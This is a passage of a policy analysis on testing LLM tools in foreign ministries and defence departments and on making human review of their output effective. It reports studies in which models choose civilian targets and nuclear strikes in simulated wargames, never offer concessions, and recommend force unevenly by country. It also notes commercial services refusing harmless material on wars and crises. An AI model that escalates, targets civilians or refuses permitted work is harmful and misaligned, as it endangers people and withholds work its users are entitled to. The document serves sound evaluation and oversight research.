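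Experts are expensive, so Solopova and colleagues also tried using a model as the grader. GPT-5.4 gave the same scores as the three analysts 80%, 63% and 75% of the time, about as often as the analysts matched each other. This agreement is good enough for sorting a large batch of answers, but it is weaker evidence that the model would catch a rare, serious mistake, because most of the items it graded were sound. People should grade every answer the model marks down, plus a random sample of the rest.

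### What counts as a serious error

The testers should define "serious error" in writing before they see any results, or they will be tempted to excuse the errors they find. A workable rule for cables is that an error is serious if it would change what the officer does or tells someone else.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists errors that models made when summarising research papers. One summary reversed a finding about which of two models came closer to human writing. Another gave the wrong name for a statistical measure, and a third confused two tools with similar names and purposes. All three summaries read smoothly. Similar errors could occur in a summary of a diplomatic cable. Swapping two ministers' positions on sanctions would be serious, but getting a committee's name slightly wrong usually wouldn't be. Leaving out a warning is also serious, but graders can only spot an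 omission if the agreed answer lists what the summary had to contain.

Tests should count refusals separately from false answers. A refusal is safer, but a tool that refuses to summarise reports of a massacre is no use to a human rights desk. Solopova and colleagues ran a model on their own hardware to write their questions because commercial services often refused harmless material about wars and humanitarian crises.

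Advice is harder to grade than a summary because there may be no agreed answer. A ministry can still list answers that are always wrong, such as those that break the law of armed conflict. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 as states in 90 simulated conflicts set in three regions, and counted how often they chose civilian targets. All three models broke the rule that attacks may be directed only at military objectives, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini.

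Drinkall also scored the models' choices for civilian casualties, and the average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test of only the first answer would not have shown this rise. Drinkall used publicly available models and calls the work a proof of concept, so the rates do not describe any armed force's own system. But the method would suit testing a planning tool, because a military lawyer can say in advance which targets are forbidden.

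### Comparing the tool with unaided staff

To judge a model's error rate, the ministry needs to know how well its staff do without the tool. If 4% of the model's summaries contain a serious error, the tool is an improvement if officers working alone make such errors in 7% of their summaries, but not if they make them in only 1%.

The ministry can split the officers at random into two groups, give both the same cases, and let only one group use the tool. The groups then swap for a second batch, so that a difference in skill between them doesn't decide the result. The graders should not know who had the tool. The ministry should also record each officer's total time, including checking, because the State Department's survey could not separate time saved by the tool from time saved by skipping the checks. This tests the officer and the tool together, which matters because people miss some of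 a model's errors.

Research on crisis advice rarely compares models with human experts. Lamparth and colleagues did so in 2024, using a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the national security experts and highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) includes no human comparison because experts on nuclear strategy disagree so sharply that the researchers would have needed answers from a wide range of people. Officers disagree much less about what ten cables contain, so a foreign ministry has less excuse for leaving out the comparison.

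### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the ministry wants to show that fewer than 1% of summaries contain a serious error. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of getting *n* summaries in a row without one would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which drops below 5% when *n* reaches 299. So 299 summaries without a serious error support a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, a vendor's demonstration of 20 perfect answers supports only a rate below about 14%.

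Even a good model will often fail a test that allows no errors. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would complete 299 cases without an error only about 22% of the time. The ministry can make the test fairer by using more cases and allowing a few errors.

| Serious errors allowed | Cases needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

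The tester has to choose which row of the table to use before the test starts. If the tester runs 299 cases, finds an error and then extends the test to 473, the model gets a second chance to pass by luck, and the confidence falls below 95%.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the real work. Asking the same question five times does not give five independent cases, and a test on 299 cables from one quiet embassy is weak evidence of how the model would perform on cables from a war zone. A sample of 299 may also include too few questions of a rare kind. Only 4.3% of the questions in *GeopoliticalQA* concern future risks, so a sample with the same mix would have about 13 of them. Even if the model answered all 13 correctly, its error rate on such questions could be as high as 21%. If warnings of future risks matter most to the ministry, it should test them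 separately with their own 299 cases.

At an error rate of 1%, StateChat's 62,000 users would receive about 620 wrong answers a week if each asked one question a week. That volume is realistic, since StateChat averaged some 67,000 prompts a week in its first ten months. The ministry might accept this rate for newspaper summaries, but it should want a rate nearer 0.1% for cables that could lead an ambassador to evacuate staff. Supporting that lower rate takes 2,995 test cases without an error. Few ministries could run that many tests, so they will have to rely on people reading the originals for such work.

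Neither the Technology Modernization Fund's case study on StateChat nor the Pentagon's launch announcement for GenAI.mil gives an error rate, so neither shows whether the system it describes would pass a test like this one.

### Finding a passage and interpreting it

*GeopoliticalQA* is the published test closest to how a desk officer uses a chatbot that searches internal files. It has 5,525 questions, and Solopova and colleagues used it to test searching and answering separately.

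All 15 search systems tested returned a passage from the right report in their top ten results at least 93% of the time. Finding the exact passage was harder. The best systems scored about 0.785 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards ranking the right passage near the top. One of these was a free model that matched a model more than ten times its size and beat three commercial services. A traditional keyword search did equally well, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used it to build the test.

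The six open-weight models that answered the questions did worse, even when the researchers gave them the right passages. They had most trouble with questions that required an inference or an assessment of risk. A model might correctly report which ports a strike had closed but misjudge whether the strike was likely to spread. Better search will therefore not fix every bad answer, and an average score can hide the problem because 69% of the questions are plain factual ones. The test is limited because a model wrote the reference answers, all the reports are public and in English, and the strongest commercial models were not among those tested.

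Intelligence analysis requires more than a correct answer. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a research review, distinguishes drafting a report from producing verified intelligence. In verified intelligence, a reader can trace every claim to a source, the stated confidence is justified, disagreements between sources are visible, and an analyst has looked for errors and planted material. The review found no study in which a language model system fully met this standard. It also describes a three-stage test, similar to Chen and colleagues', in which models could produce structured drafts at the earlier stages but none wrote an acceptable report on who was behind a complex attack. A ministry that wants to use a model for analysis should score each of the four qualities separately, because good prose can lead a grader to overlook their absence.

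Microsoft Copilot, which the British Foreign Office and the New Zealand Defence Force use, has had at least one informal trial on military documents. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) gave it a handbook and a mission report to summarise and thought it did well. They also asked it which documents it could summarise, but when they repeated the conversation on another day, they got a different list for no apparent reason, so it is worth running each test case more than once. They did not score its answers, and the model behind Copilot has changed since.

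### Do language models escalate?

The best-known research tests models on running a country in a crisis, a much rarer task than summarising cables. Rivera and colleagues started the debate about this use with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), which tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model played eight countries for 14 days, choosing every day from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions without warning. Rivera and colleagues suggested that the models may have learned this from academic writing, which covers how states escalate more than how they stop, but they did not test the idea. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu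 and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later models in 2025, and that better reasoning did not prevent it.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argued that users can control much of language models' tendency to escalate. They repeated Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be harder to restrain. They varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. They also added a short instruction to think privately before acting, either about balancing goals against risks or about de-escalation. They ran each version ten times.

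| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, standard instructions | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Told to balance goals and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Told to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

With the de-escalation instruction, the model never chose a nuclear action. Adding 50 words of academic advice about escalation cut the score by only 8%.

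This is good evidence against the claim that a model has a fixed tendency to escalate, but weaker support for Elbaum and Panter's conclusion that calls to restrict these models are premature. They tested only one model, and tension in the simulated world still rose over the 14 days, though about 40% less. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would score very well. If a few dozen words about de-escalation can change the advice this much, a planner who asks the model to "show resolve" may push it just as far towards escalation without noticing.

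Payne tested newer models by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice. In his main text, Payne attributes this to a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, but in some footnotes he describes it as the model's own choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

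GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. The published percentages imply that it used nuclear weapons in one of the six games it played without a deadline (counting both sides when it played itself) and in all eight with one. Payne cautions that the deadline games also had different storylines. But *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern in a simpler setting. Four models played 320 games, and 65% of the standard games ended in war, compared with 100% when the models knew the game would last exactly ten rounds and 42.5% when they could talk to each other. Game theorists would expect more wars when the final round is known, because a player then has no reason to protect its reputation in that round. These studies therefore partly measure the effects of the game's rules, and human players might respond to those rules similarly.

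### Playing a leader and advising an official

The nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues is closer to a test of advice. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 151 scenarios written by experts and asked what a state should do. Varying the countries and wording produced 9,514 questions, and each model answered every one five times. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and actual use in under 2%.

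Both studies tested GPT-5.2, but the studies' figures differ (64% against under 2%), partly because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of games of that length. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up, since the model in Payne's games had an opponent, a memory of being threatened and a contest to win.

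An official who asks a chatbot for advice has none of these, and she can reject the answer. The escalation rates from wargames are therefore very weak evidence of how often an embassy chatbot would give dangerous advice. Jensen and colleagues likewise do not regard their own questions as an approximation of real use. They recommend testing the finished system, with its instructions, documents and tools, because it may behave differently from the underlying model.

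Wargames are more useful for deciding what to look for, such as the absence of concessions in Payne's games. An official who asks for five options in a trade dispute will choose among the five she gets, and if the model tends to leave out compromises, reviewing the list will not add them. Jensen and colleagues found something related when they reran a small sample of questions and let the models reject all the listed answers. On arms control, the models did so in 14 of 24 cases, and in all 14 they proposed conditional cooperation, which the original choice between "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" had ruled out. A ministry can test a model for such omissions by having experienced diplomats list the serious options in 50 past disputes and counting how many of those options the model finds.

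### Country names, wording and luck

Models can give different advice on the same crisis when only the country's name changes. In a study published in 2025, Jensen and colleagues questioned seven models from 2024 on 400 foreign-policy scenarios. When the only choices were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smaller Llama 3.1 recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia.

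In the nuclear benchmark, by contrast, the models recommended nuclear threats or use in about 10% of answers when advising the United States, the lowest average of the nine countries, and in 31% when advising North Korea. The two results do not contradict each other, because the benchmark used newer models and different questions. But because they differ, a ministry can't correct for the effect with a simple rule, such as assuming that models are too aggressive when they advise Washington.

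Not every difference is a bias. In one follow-up, a quarter of the answers about China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, which is a legitimate consideration for an adviser. Testers need a baseline to tell whether a difference is a bias. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) used UN Security Council records. It had four smaller models vote as each of the five permanent members on 66 failed draft resolutions, and compared their answers with the real votes. The models made the Western members more supportive than they had been, so a diplomat who relied on such a model to count votes could wrongly expect France's support.

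Another of their tests is less convincing. They told the models, falsely, that a single veto had blocked a resolution and asked who had cast it. The models mostly named Russia. Choi and colleagues count this as bias, but Russia has used its veto more than any other member, so it is a sensible guess without other information. Across all five tests, the models leaned against China and Russia and towards the three Western members. A ministry can avoid the problem for past votes by having the tool look them up in a database.

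The wording of a prompt and the options it offers can also change what a model recommends. In the nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. The share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, while the other five models showed no significant change. In the 2025 scenarios, all the models recommended large interventions less often when the list of options included a moderate one. An official who asks "Should we impose sanctions or do nothing?" may therefore get sanctions from a model that would have suggested a quiet protest if that had been an option.

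Sometimes a model's advice changes when the same question is repeated. In the crisis scenarios of the nuclear benchmark, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the questions. On 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, so consistency does not prove good judgement. Jensen and colleagues set the temperature at 1 and shuffled the order of the options. A department that chose a lower temperature would probably get more consistent answers, whether they were right or wrong.

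A ministry can check for all of this with the same set of cases. One case might ask whether to accept a neighbour's offer of talks on fishing rights. The testers ask it neutrally, then as "Why should we reject this offer?", then with a deadline of tonight, and then with another country's name and the same facts. They run each version five times in separate conversations, for a total of 20 answers. If the recommendation changes even though the facts are the same, the tool should not give recommendations on that kind of question. It may still be useful for listing the arguments on each side, and the testers can grade those lists for completeness.

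### After the model changes

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, which replaced Claude in StateChat, so the State Department would need its own results for that model. Changes to the standing instructions or the search system can also alter the answers, so the department would need to repeat at least a shorter version of the tests after each change.

The ministry can repeat the test only if it has kept the cases, the agreed answers and the grading rules. It should keep these from the supplier and replace some of the cases each year so that the test covers recent events. The old and new models should answer the same cases, because the most useful result is often a list of questions that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

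Grading takes most of the time. If an expert needs 15 minutes per case, 299 cases take about 75 hours, or two working weeks for one person. A ministry that negotiates 30 days' notice of updates can manage this with two or three graders. If a ministry loses its supplier within a week, as the State Department lost Anthropic, it should grade its most sensitive task first and switch off the others until it has tested them.

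## Making human review of AI output effective

A test can show that a model gets one summary in a hundred seriously wrong, but someone still has to identify which one. Governments usually leave this to the user, as the New Zealand Defence Force does with Copilot and the US Air Force did with NIPRGPT. Such rules establish who is to blame for a mistake but do little to help anyone find it.

A reviewer needs time, the sources, knowledge of the subject and the freedom to disagree, and lacking any one of these can make the review ineffective. A desk officer who gets a one-page summary of forty cables ten minutes before a meeting doesn't have time to check the cables. With a whole afternoon but no links to the cables, she could judge only whether the summary sounded right, which it nearly always does. A newcomer with enough time and the sources might still miss that the summary names a minister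 who left office in the spring. An expert would notice the error, but she may not say so if the ambassador has already repeated the claim, or if her manager grades her on how often she uses the tool.

### Why people accept wrong answers

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias causes. People make errors of commission when they follow a system's wrong advice, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system did not alert them. An officer makes the first kind if she repeats a date that the chatbot invented, and the second if she never asks about a warning that its summary left out.

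Limited attention explains much of why human review fails. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites Parasuraman and Manzey's review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people skip independent checks most when their mental workload is heavy. An embassy's review is therefore likely to be weakest in a crisis, when staff have the most to read and mistakes are most serious. Language models add to the problem because their fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible.

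Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita trace automation bias to users, to the design of the system and to the organisation around it. Their case study of users is Tesla's Autopilot, which steers a car but needs the driver to watch the road. In 2016, weeks before the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's then president wrote that he had missed exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". The driver who died had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts. US regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. When Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023, it added more prominent warnings but no training, and drivers could ignore the new safety features. A line under every chatbot answer telling staff to check it is the same kind of remedy, and many staff will stop noticing it.

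A study of Airbus and Boeing cockpits concluded that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends consistent design, which may be hard to achieve on a portal like GenAI.mil that offers separate products from several companies.

Organisations can also build the bias into their procedures. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita contrast the Army's use of its Patriot missile system, which leaned towards trusting the machine, with the Navy's use of its Aegis combat system, which leaned towards trusting people. In 2003 automated Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft. An Army general, quoted by Breaking Defense, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic". The British Post Office made a similar mistake without AI or time pressure. Its faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters,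 because those in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were thieves than that the software was faulty.

Trusting a system's output too little can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) uses the same incident as a case study in how poor software development and purchasing contribute to military accidents. It also describes a flaw that made a Patriot computer track missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the flaw and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to run the computer for so long without a restart.

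The two explanations are compatible, since bad design makes bad judgement more likely. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) goes further, arguing that the conditions for meaningful oversight of a weapon are largely fixed once it is in service. Office chatbots are easier to change. A year after launch, a ministry can still add source links or give reviewers more time if its contract and budget allow.

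### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

The largest experiment on AI advice in a national security task involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) describes how participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten more aircraft, with part of the image hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and the researchers described this source as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing and training.

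People who knew least about AI switched their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a little more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who have some experience of AI and think they understand it, but don't yet know how it fails. A one-hour introduction to a chatbot could conceivably make a complete novice more trusting. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because it compared people with different levels of background and didn't follow anyone through a course.

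People who were better at the task also switched to the AI's advice less often, by about 1.1 percentage points for each practice round they had got right. Switching was about 3.5 points more common in the harder rounds. The advice was right about half the time, so switching was not always a mistake.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to find the answer themselves. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages are of all the easier rounds, including ones where the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public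 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

The cadets also switched more often when their adviser was described as thoroughly tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was described as unfinished (4.6%). The description made little difference to how often the public switched. A ministry should want its reviewers to behave like the cadets and base their trust on evidence.

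Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education explains the result, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and they did so three years after the public. The cadets were also much better at the task. They scored 77% in the practice round, while the public scored 52%, which is close to guessing when there are only two answers. Adjusting for practice scores may not remove the whole effect of that difference.

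The finding on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, is less convincing. The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. But the comparison seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. The 702 members of the public had five easier rounds each and got AI advice in about 45% of them. That is about 1,580 rounds, close to the 1,592 in the comparison. People whose first answer was correct had no reason to change it, so keeping it shouldn't count as rejecting advice.

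The same figures give a rough idea of whether the advice helped. If it was correct in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, they switched to the right answer about 29 times and to the wrong one 20 times, a gain small enough to be due to chance. On the same assumption, the public switched to the right answer about 78 times and to the wrong one 143 times. Advice of the same quality seems to have made the public less accurate and perhaps helped the cadets slightly. A system that is right much more than half the time should help more, especially if its users can recognise its mistakes.

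### When the advice comes as text

Identifying an aircraft is much simpler than judging a summary. *From Text to Trust* (2025) asked people to predict incomes and criminal reoffending with the help of an AI's recommendation, and gave some of them a language model's written analysis as well. Whether they read it all at once or in stages, the analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or how often they followed the AI when it was wrong. A ministry therefore shouldn't assume that a chatbot's answer is safer because it comes with reasons.

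Extra time may not help much by itself either. In an experiment with 1,364 people, reported in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), accuracy stayed between about 60% and 75% however long participants took to answer. This is weak evidence, because they may have spent longer on harder questions. Still, an officer probably gains less from rereading a summary for another ten minutes than from opening one of the cables it summarises.

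Over-reliance on chatbots is hard to study. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) attributes this to their long, conversational answers and the variety of tasks people give them. A researcher can count how often someone changes "friend" to "enemy", but checking a summary may mean verifying 20 claims and noticing that two more are missing. None of these experiments gave working diplomats or intelligence analysts a language model, so their results can't be used to estimate a foreign ministry's error rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. It adds that the size of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, all of which a ministry can influence.

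### A report to Congress in five hours

At the Hudson Institute in June 2026, the Pentagon's Emil Michael described one use of GenAI.mil. He said an official who owes Congress an annual report can load the relevant papers and have the model draft it, which takes five hours instead of 200 hours of staff time. The interviewer then asked about false output and about staff relying on the model instead of thinking for themselves (transcript of *Winning the Innovation Competition*, Hudson Institute, 2026). Michael replied that there are "risks in everything", mentioned training and written policies, and compared the rules to those for using a web browser. He did not say who checks a report before it goes to Congress.

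The comparison with a browser is misleading because a browser displays pages that other people wrote, while a model writes new text that goes out under the department's name. Training is also limited. Michael said 50,000 people had taken an hour-long course, about 3% of the 1.5 million users he claimed. A month earlier, Stanley had told a House subcommittee that the platform had trained more than 30,000 people out of over 1.2 million (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026).

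There is still a good case for using AI here. Congress required 500 reports from the Pentagon in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026). If each took 200 hours and a model saved 195 of them, the department would save 273,000 hours a year, roughly the work of 130 full-time staff, who could instead work on the programmes the reports describe. Many reports also repeat last year's structure with new figures, and tired people make mistakes in such dull work too.

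Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon science official, said that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to write a report and told him a week later that it was "the best report we've written in the past five years". He did not identify the report, and the team was judging its own report, written with a tool that had saved it work. The Pentagon did not answer Rogelberg's request for comment. Officials have not said how many errors these reports contain, or how many the older, human-written ones did. Congress uses such reports to decide what to fund and investigate, so its committees would be better judges than the team that wrote them.

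### How many errors get past a reviewer?

The error rates in this example are illustrative and do not come from GenAI.mil. A model drafts a report containing 200 factual claims and gets 2% of them wrong, or four on average. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the errors leaves 0.8 on average. Each claim then has a 0.4% chance of being both wrong and missed, so the chance that at least one error survives is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, that chance rises to about 87%.

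| Review of 200 claims, 2% of them wrong | Errors left on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 98% |
| 60 claims picked at random, every error found | 2.8 | 94% |
| One reviewer who catches 50% | 2 | 87% |
| One reviewer who catches 80% | 0.8 | 55% |
| Two independent reviewers who each catch 80% | 0.16 | 15% |

A full check takes almost 17 hours at five minutes a claim. A reviewer who spent all of the five hours Michael mentioned on checking would get through only 60 claims (second row of the table).

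Even with a full check, the report would take 22 hours, five for drafting and 17 for checking, which saves 178 of the original 200. At least for reports like this one, speed and accuracy conflict much less than officials or critics tend to suggest. Skipping the check would save only 17 more hours and make the department much more likely to mislead Congress.

A more accurate model would help, though perhaps by less than its test scores suggest. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently very accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. For instance, if a model's error rate fell from 10% to 1%, but its reviewers relaxed and caught 30% of errors instead of 80%, the share of claims that were wrong and uncaught would fall from 2% to 0.7%. That is a drop of about two-thirds, compared with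 a 90% drop in the model's own errors.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a reviewer can recognise each one. It also counts only errors in what the report says, not omissions. For example, checking each claim will not reveal that the model left out a failed missile test.

### An exercise order in six weeks

Michael (2026) gave a larger example in written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee. An operations order tells the units under an Army corps what to do, when and with what support. He said that producing one had in the past taken a team of technical writers six to nine months, because they had to reproduce the expertise of hundreds of senior staff officers in more than 2,000 pages. Military Times reported from the department's testimony that the XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write a complete exercise order for the Southern Command area, which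 covers most of Latin America, in six weeks with nine writers.

That is four to six times faster, with far fewer people. One official told the Washington Examiner, in *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, that staff across the forces had cut months of work to days. The military value could be considerable, because a headquarters that writes a plan in six weeks rather than nine months is less likely to find that the enemy has moved in the meantime, and can write a second version when circumstances change. This corps also has relevant experience. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite earlier research which found that 20 of its staff, using the Maven system, performed as well as an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people.

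Unlike the targeting result, the order has no standard of comparison. The Pentagon has not published the number of errors in the order, the length of the final text or the names of the experts who reviewed it. If it ran to 2,000 pages like earlier orders, nine people working 40 hours a week had about 65 minutes per page for everything, including prompting, reading and correcting. That is enough for a serious review, unlike the five hours for a report to Congress, but it is not generous. If each page had ten checkable claims, also an illustrative figure, checking them all at five minutes each would take about 1,670 of the 2,160 hours available. At the error rates from the example above, about 80 mistakes would remain.

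The page on fuel in an order may also be correct by itself but contradict the page on routes, so a reviewer has to compare sections as well as check facts. When hundreds of staff officers wrote an order, they caught some of these conflicts as they worked. The logistics officer, for example, would object if the plan sent his trucks over a weak bridge. Nine writers reading carefully can't catch everything those officers would have.

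An exercise is a good place to test how much this matters, because a bad instruction there may waste time and embarrass people but usually kills no one. The umpires could record every problem caused by the written order and compare the total with that from an exercise whose order people wrote without AI. The Pentagon should have that comparison before any corps uses the method in a real operation.

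### Which remedies are worth the cost?

| Remedy | Evidence | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source link for each claim | Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking is easy | Low once built, plus reading time | Facts that the model left out |
| A human judgement recorded first | Experiments show less over-reliance | Minutes for a forecast, hours for a long summary | Facts the officer never knew |
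| A second independent analyst | The arithmetic is strong if their mistakes are unrelated | Twice the review time | Blind spots that both share |
| Planted errors | No experiment described here tested them | Preparation, and care to remove them all | Mistakes unlike the planted ones |
| Review scaled to stakes | Bias appears to vary with task and accountability | Low, and it saves time on routine work | Tasks that someone rated too low |

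Source links are the best place to start, provided they lead to the exact passage. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when verifying the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A link to a 60-page report does not make checking that easy, and it may do harm, because an answer full of links looks as though someone has checked it. Exact links would also save time, which matters because some StateChat users found checking slower than doing the work themselves.

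*Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence for having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. An analyst might write "I expect the government to accept talks, fairly confident" before opening the model's assessment. She can see when the assessment has changed her mind, and ask whether she was persuaded by a new fact or just a confident tone. This does not remove the bias, since everyone in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment recorded an answer first and they still switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. The method makes little sense for routine summaries, because an officer who has to read forty cables to form her own view no longer needs a summary.

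A second analyst cuts the chance of a surviving error from 55% to 15% in the example, but only if she works independently. People defer to colleagues as well as to machines. The West Point cadets switched at almost the same rate for a human analyst as for an AI. The second reviewer should start from the draft and the sources without seeing the first reviewer's comments, and a third person can compare what they found. A second language model is a cheaper reviewer, but it may repeat the first one's mistakes.

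A ministry can estimate what share of mistakes its reviewers catch by planting errors in drafts. None of the official claims include this figure. Someone inserts 20 false statements into a set of drafts, keeps a list, and counts how many the reviewers correct. If they correct 16, the estimate is 80%, although with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The exercise should use copies that can never be sent out, because a planted error that reached a foreign government would be worse than most real ones. Managers also have to promise not to use the results against individuals, or reviewers will concentrate on planted errors and neglect everything else.

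Matching the amount of review to the stakes makes the other remedies practical. In the 200-claim report, perhaps 40 claims could change how a committee votes. Two independent reviewers could each check those in a little over three hours, and the chance of an error surviving among them would be about 3%. One person could then read the other 160 more quickly. Choosing the 40 is difficult, so someone who knows the committee's concerns should do it, not the model. The rating of a document's stakes should also be updated when its use changes, because a background note that nobody checked closely may end up in a minister's speech.

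A sensible minimum for most ministries would be to link all AI output to specific source passages and adopt a written scale of stakes, with a second reviewer at the highest level. Planting errors a few times a year would show whether these measures work. Having reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's is worth the effort for forecasts and assessments, which depend on opinion and cannot be disproved by checking a linked source.

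### What junior analysts stop learning

All of these methods depend on people who know the subject well enough to disagree with a model. Analysts have usually acquired that knowledge by writing first drafts and having a senior colleague criticise them in detail. One interviewee told Good Morning America that AI can now "almost write the first draft of the intelligence report", leaving a human analyst to review it. That is efficient for someone with 20 years' experience, but a new analyst who has never had to choose what goes into a report may never learn what the reports usually leave out.

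Recent research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that people who got fluent help from a language model felt they understood the material well but learned least. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who were worse at identifying aircraft were more likely to defer to advice. This evidence is indirect, but analysts who lose skill will probably defer more, which gives them even less practice. None of these studies followed analysts over several years, so the size of the loss is unknown.

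AI could also give analysts more time to consult original sources. A junior analyst who no longer spends her mornings reformatting press summaries could read more cables or telephone someone who was at a meeting. That depends on whether her manager leaves her the time or assigns her more summaries.

Ministries can protect the skill with moderate effort by having new analysts write, say, one assessment in five without a model, which a senior colleague would mark as usual. These assessments would also provide the unaided results a ministry needs for testing, and the practice would let an office keep working when a supplier becomes unavailable, as Anthropic did for StateChat within a week.

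### Several offices, one model

When a whole department uses one model, the model's mistakes can look like agreement between teams. An embassy, a regional desk and a planning staff might each ask it why a neighbouring country has moved troops, and each report that the move is probably an exercise. A minister who reads all three reports will think that three teams reached the same conclusion independently, when they may all have adopted the model's first guess. If three analysts each overlooked a warning 20% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three would miss it in only 0.8% of cases. If they relied on the same summary, they could all miss the warning almost every time the summary omitted it.

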